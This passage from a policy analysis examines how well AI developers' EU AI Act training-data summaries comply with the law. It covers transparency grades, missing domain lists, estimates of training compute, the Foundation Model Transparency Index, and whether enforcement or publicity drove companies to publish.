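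| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 38 | 20 |
| Later in 2026 | 80 | 64 | 46 |

The AI Accountability Lab gave most of the August summaries a C for transparency and graded them between C- and D for usefulness. Many providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. The archive changes over time, so readers could not work out which pages a model was trained on. Some providers used phrases such as "may use", which left it unclear whether they had filtered out illegal content. xAI did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

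The most serious gap was that no provider had named the websites it scraped, although the template plainly asks for a list of domains. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary named no domains, so it provided no evidence for or against the claim. Some companies, including Mistral, also left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need in order to block them.

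The summaries were also hard to find. The lab came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's almost by accident, on separate pages, and OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act. The researchers may therefore have missed some summaries in earlier rounds, so part of the rise since January may come from better searching.

Firms published more summaries, but the share of models with one did not rise. In August the lab had found summaries for about two-thirds of the models on its two lists combined, and in the later tally the share was 63%. The comparison is rough because one summary can cover several models. Many of the models added to the missing list, such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, had come out well before August 2026, so the list grew partly because the lab searched more widely.

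The big developers' summaries didn't get much better either. In the later tally, every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI got a C or C+ for transparency. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got the same grades as the one for GPT-5.2, a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Microsoft improved a little. The summary for its image model MAI-Image-2.6 got a C for usefulness, up from a D+ for two earlier versions. Only 15 of the 64 graded summaries got an A or B for transparency. Most of those came from smaller European developers and public projects, though NVIDIA also got a B.

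The researchers offered to discuss their January findings with four providers, but only the Swiss team behind Apertus had accepted by the time they wrote their paper. The team agreed with the criticisms and promised to take them into account. Its next summary, for Apertus v1.5, got a B+ for transparency, down from an A. This is only one case, but it doesn't suggest that direct feedback raises grades.

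Even a complete summary might leave out the most important information. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that companies will not become accountable while the practices, standards and reasons behind their models stay hidden. That may be right, but the domain list would be a large improvement for anyone who wants to know whether a company used their work.

### Guessing which models the law covers

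The researchers can't say that a summary is missing until they have decided that the law requires one, and they often lack the facts to decide. For GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI published a summary for the Luna version but not for Sol. If Sol was made by training Luna further, Luna's summary might cover it, or OpenAI might have to publish only a short supplement about the extra data.

The lab plans to treat Luna and Sol as separate models, partly because it believes both have systemic risk. That reasoning is doubtful, because under the Commission's guidelines, versions from the same pre-training run normally count as one model, whatever their risk. But the lab cannot tell whether Luna and Sol share a run.

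Claude Opus 4.1 is also on the missing list. Anthropic released it on 5 August 2025, three days after the duty began, but had released Claude Opus 4 that May. If both models came from the same pre-training run, the grace period for older models may cover Opus 4.1, and Anthropic would have until August 2027 to comply. Warso had warned that companies might extend the grace period by presenting new models as updates.

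Other models are on neither list. The later tally has no separate entry for GPT-5, which Open Future had singled out, or for Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot that the lab had mentioned in August as reportedly comparable with the larger American ones. The lab may have doubted whether Moonshot had placed Kimi K3 on the EU market, but it gave no reason in the tally.

An official list under Article 52(6) would have settled some of this. If it grouped versions by training run, it would show whether Luna and Sol are one model, though developers would have reason to object. The date a model entered the EU market would be less sensitive and nearly as useful to the researchers. Providers already have to give that date in the summary, but researchers can't get it there when there is no summary.

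The EU's public list would not have helped with many of the smaller models, because it covers only models with systemic risk. The missing models include two versions of Velvet, from the Italian company Almawave, with 2 billion parameters each. A model of that size would need to be trained on more than 800 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, over fifty times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission could designate such a model anyway, but it has no obvious reason to.

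### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tested a broader kind of public pressure with their Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scores large developers on 100 indicators, covering how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. A developer gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The index has no legal force, so any effect it has must come from publicity.

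The first edition, in October 2023, scored ten developers, who averaged 37 out of 100. They did worst on the facts most relevant here, earning about 20% of the points for data and 17% for compute. No company earned a point for disclosing the copyright or licence status of its training data, according to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026).

Six months later the average had risen to 58. The researchers had changed their method and asked developers to submit reports, and 14 did. On average, each company disclosed new information on almost 17 indicators. This is good evidence that outsiders can get information by asking for it and publishing a ranking, although the companies that took part were probably more willing to disclose than most.

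In the third edition, published in December 2025, the average score fell to about 40, and companies were again most secretive about training data, compute, and how people used their models. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and from the inclusion of less open companies, such as xAI, which scored 14. The scores still show that publicity had not made openness normal, even if not every developer became more secretive.

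IBM ranked first in that edition with a score of 95. Yet the AI Accountability Lab's later tally includes no summary from IBM and lists four of its Granite models as lacking one. IBM may have published most of the same facts elsewhere, and a researcher with enough time could look for them. But someone comparing thirty companies needs those facts in the same format, which is a practical argument for both the template and an official list.

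### How Epoch AI counts the largest models

Training compute usually determines whether a model belongs on the Commission's list, and outsiders have tried to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, uses the developer's figures where it can. It calculates compute by the same two methods as the Commission's guidelines, one based on the model's architecture and the other on the hardware.

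If a company discloses too little for either method, Epoch looks for indirect evidence, such as the size of the company's data centres or remarks by its executives. It may also compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. This comparison overestimates the compute of unusually efficient models, and would have done so by a wide margin for DeepSeek-V3.

Epoch gives each estimate a confidence grade. Its best estimates should be within a factor of about three of the true figure, while speculative ones may be wrong by a factor of thirty. It puts GPT-4 at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if that estimate is within a factor of three, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.3 × 10²⁵, which could be above or below the EU's threshold. The margin for providers' own figures is much narrower, at 30%.

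In spring 2026, some press summaries put the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at 12, and others put it at more than 30. Journalists probably confused two numbers from the same Epoch analysis, which had identified over 30 models from 12 developers by June 2025. Even the higher number was out of date by then. Epoch had found that about two such models appeared each month during 2024, and at that rate there would be more than 60 by late 2026. The researchers Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028.

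An official list would not match Epoch's count even if all of Epoch's estimates were right. Epoch includes models that are not on sale in the EU, and it may count two releases that the Commission would treat as one model. The Commission could also add models below the threshold or exclude some above it. Researchers can use Epoch's count to estimate roughly how many models the list would contain, but a company can't use it to find out whether a model it has bought would be listed.

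Epoch's work also bears on whether training compute is secret. A company could reasonably say that an estimate with a threefold error leaves its exact figure unknown. It would be harder to say that a broad range, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, is secret if specialists had already placed the model well inside it. For a model near 10²⁵, though, publishing the range would tell them which side of that figure the model falls on.

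### Publicity or enforcement

The dates suggest that the AI Office's powers did more than criticism to get the late summaries published. Open Future complained in December 2025, the lab found no summaries from the six best-known developers in January, and the press took up the story in March. By late March, none of the six had published one. By 7 August, five days after fines became possible, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral had each published some.

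Events in the autumn support the same conclusion. In early August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. Euractiv reported that later that month the Commission formally contacted developers that had not published the form. The later tally includes summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. Nobody has shown that the Commission wrote to these three companies, and some of their summaries may have been online earlier, but before that they had ignored months of criticism of the industry.

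Criticism may have had an effect through the regulator. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was questioning whether leading companies complied, and the lab has been sharing its results with the AI Office. A free list of missing summaries would save an office with few staff a good deal of work, but it isn't known whether the office started from one before sending its requests in August.

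Some companies also published summaries when they faced no penalty for not doing so. The later tally includes summaries for Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-2, which came out in 2023 and don't need them until August 2027. Microsoft may just have found it easier to deal with all its models at once. Fear of a fine is also unlikely to explain Hugging Face's early summary for SmolLM3.

A fairly simple study could distinguish between these explanations. The template requires each summary to show the date of its last update and links to earlier versions. Researchers could compare those dates with the dates of news stories, the start of enforcement and any letters the Commission was willing to confirm. If most first versions appeared in the last weeks of July 2026, the deadline probably prompted them, whereas a cluster in March would suggest that press coverage did.

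So far, enforcement has been more reliable at getting firms to publish documents than at making those documents good. The missing domain lists will be a clearer test, because the requirement is specific and AI Accountability Lab has publicly reported that nobody meets it. The lab says the AI Office is now investigating compliance with the rules on summaries. If the lists appear only after the Office fines someone or threatens to, the case for relying on enforcement rather than publicity will be much stronger.

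The same reasoning is discouraging for anyone waiting for the Article 52(6) list. A regulator had the power to fine companies that published no summary, but nobody can fine the Commission for failing to publish the list. Critics would have to rely mostly on publicity, which had little visible effect on the largest developers until enforcement began.
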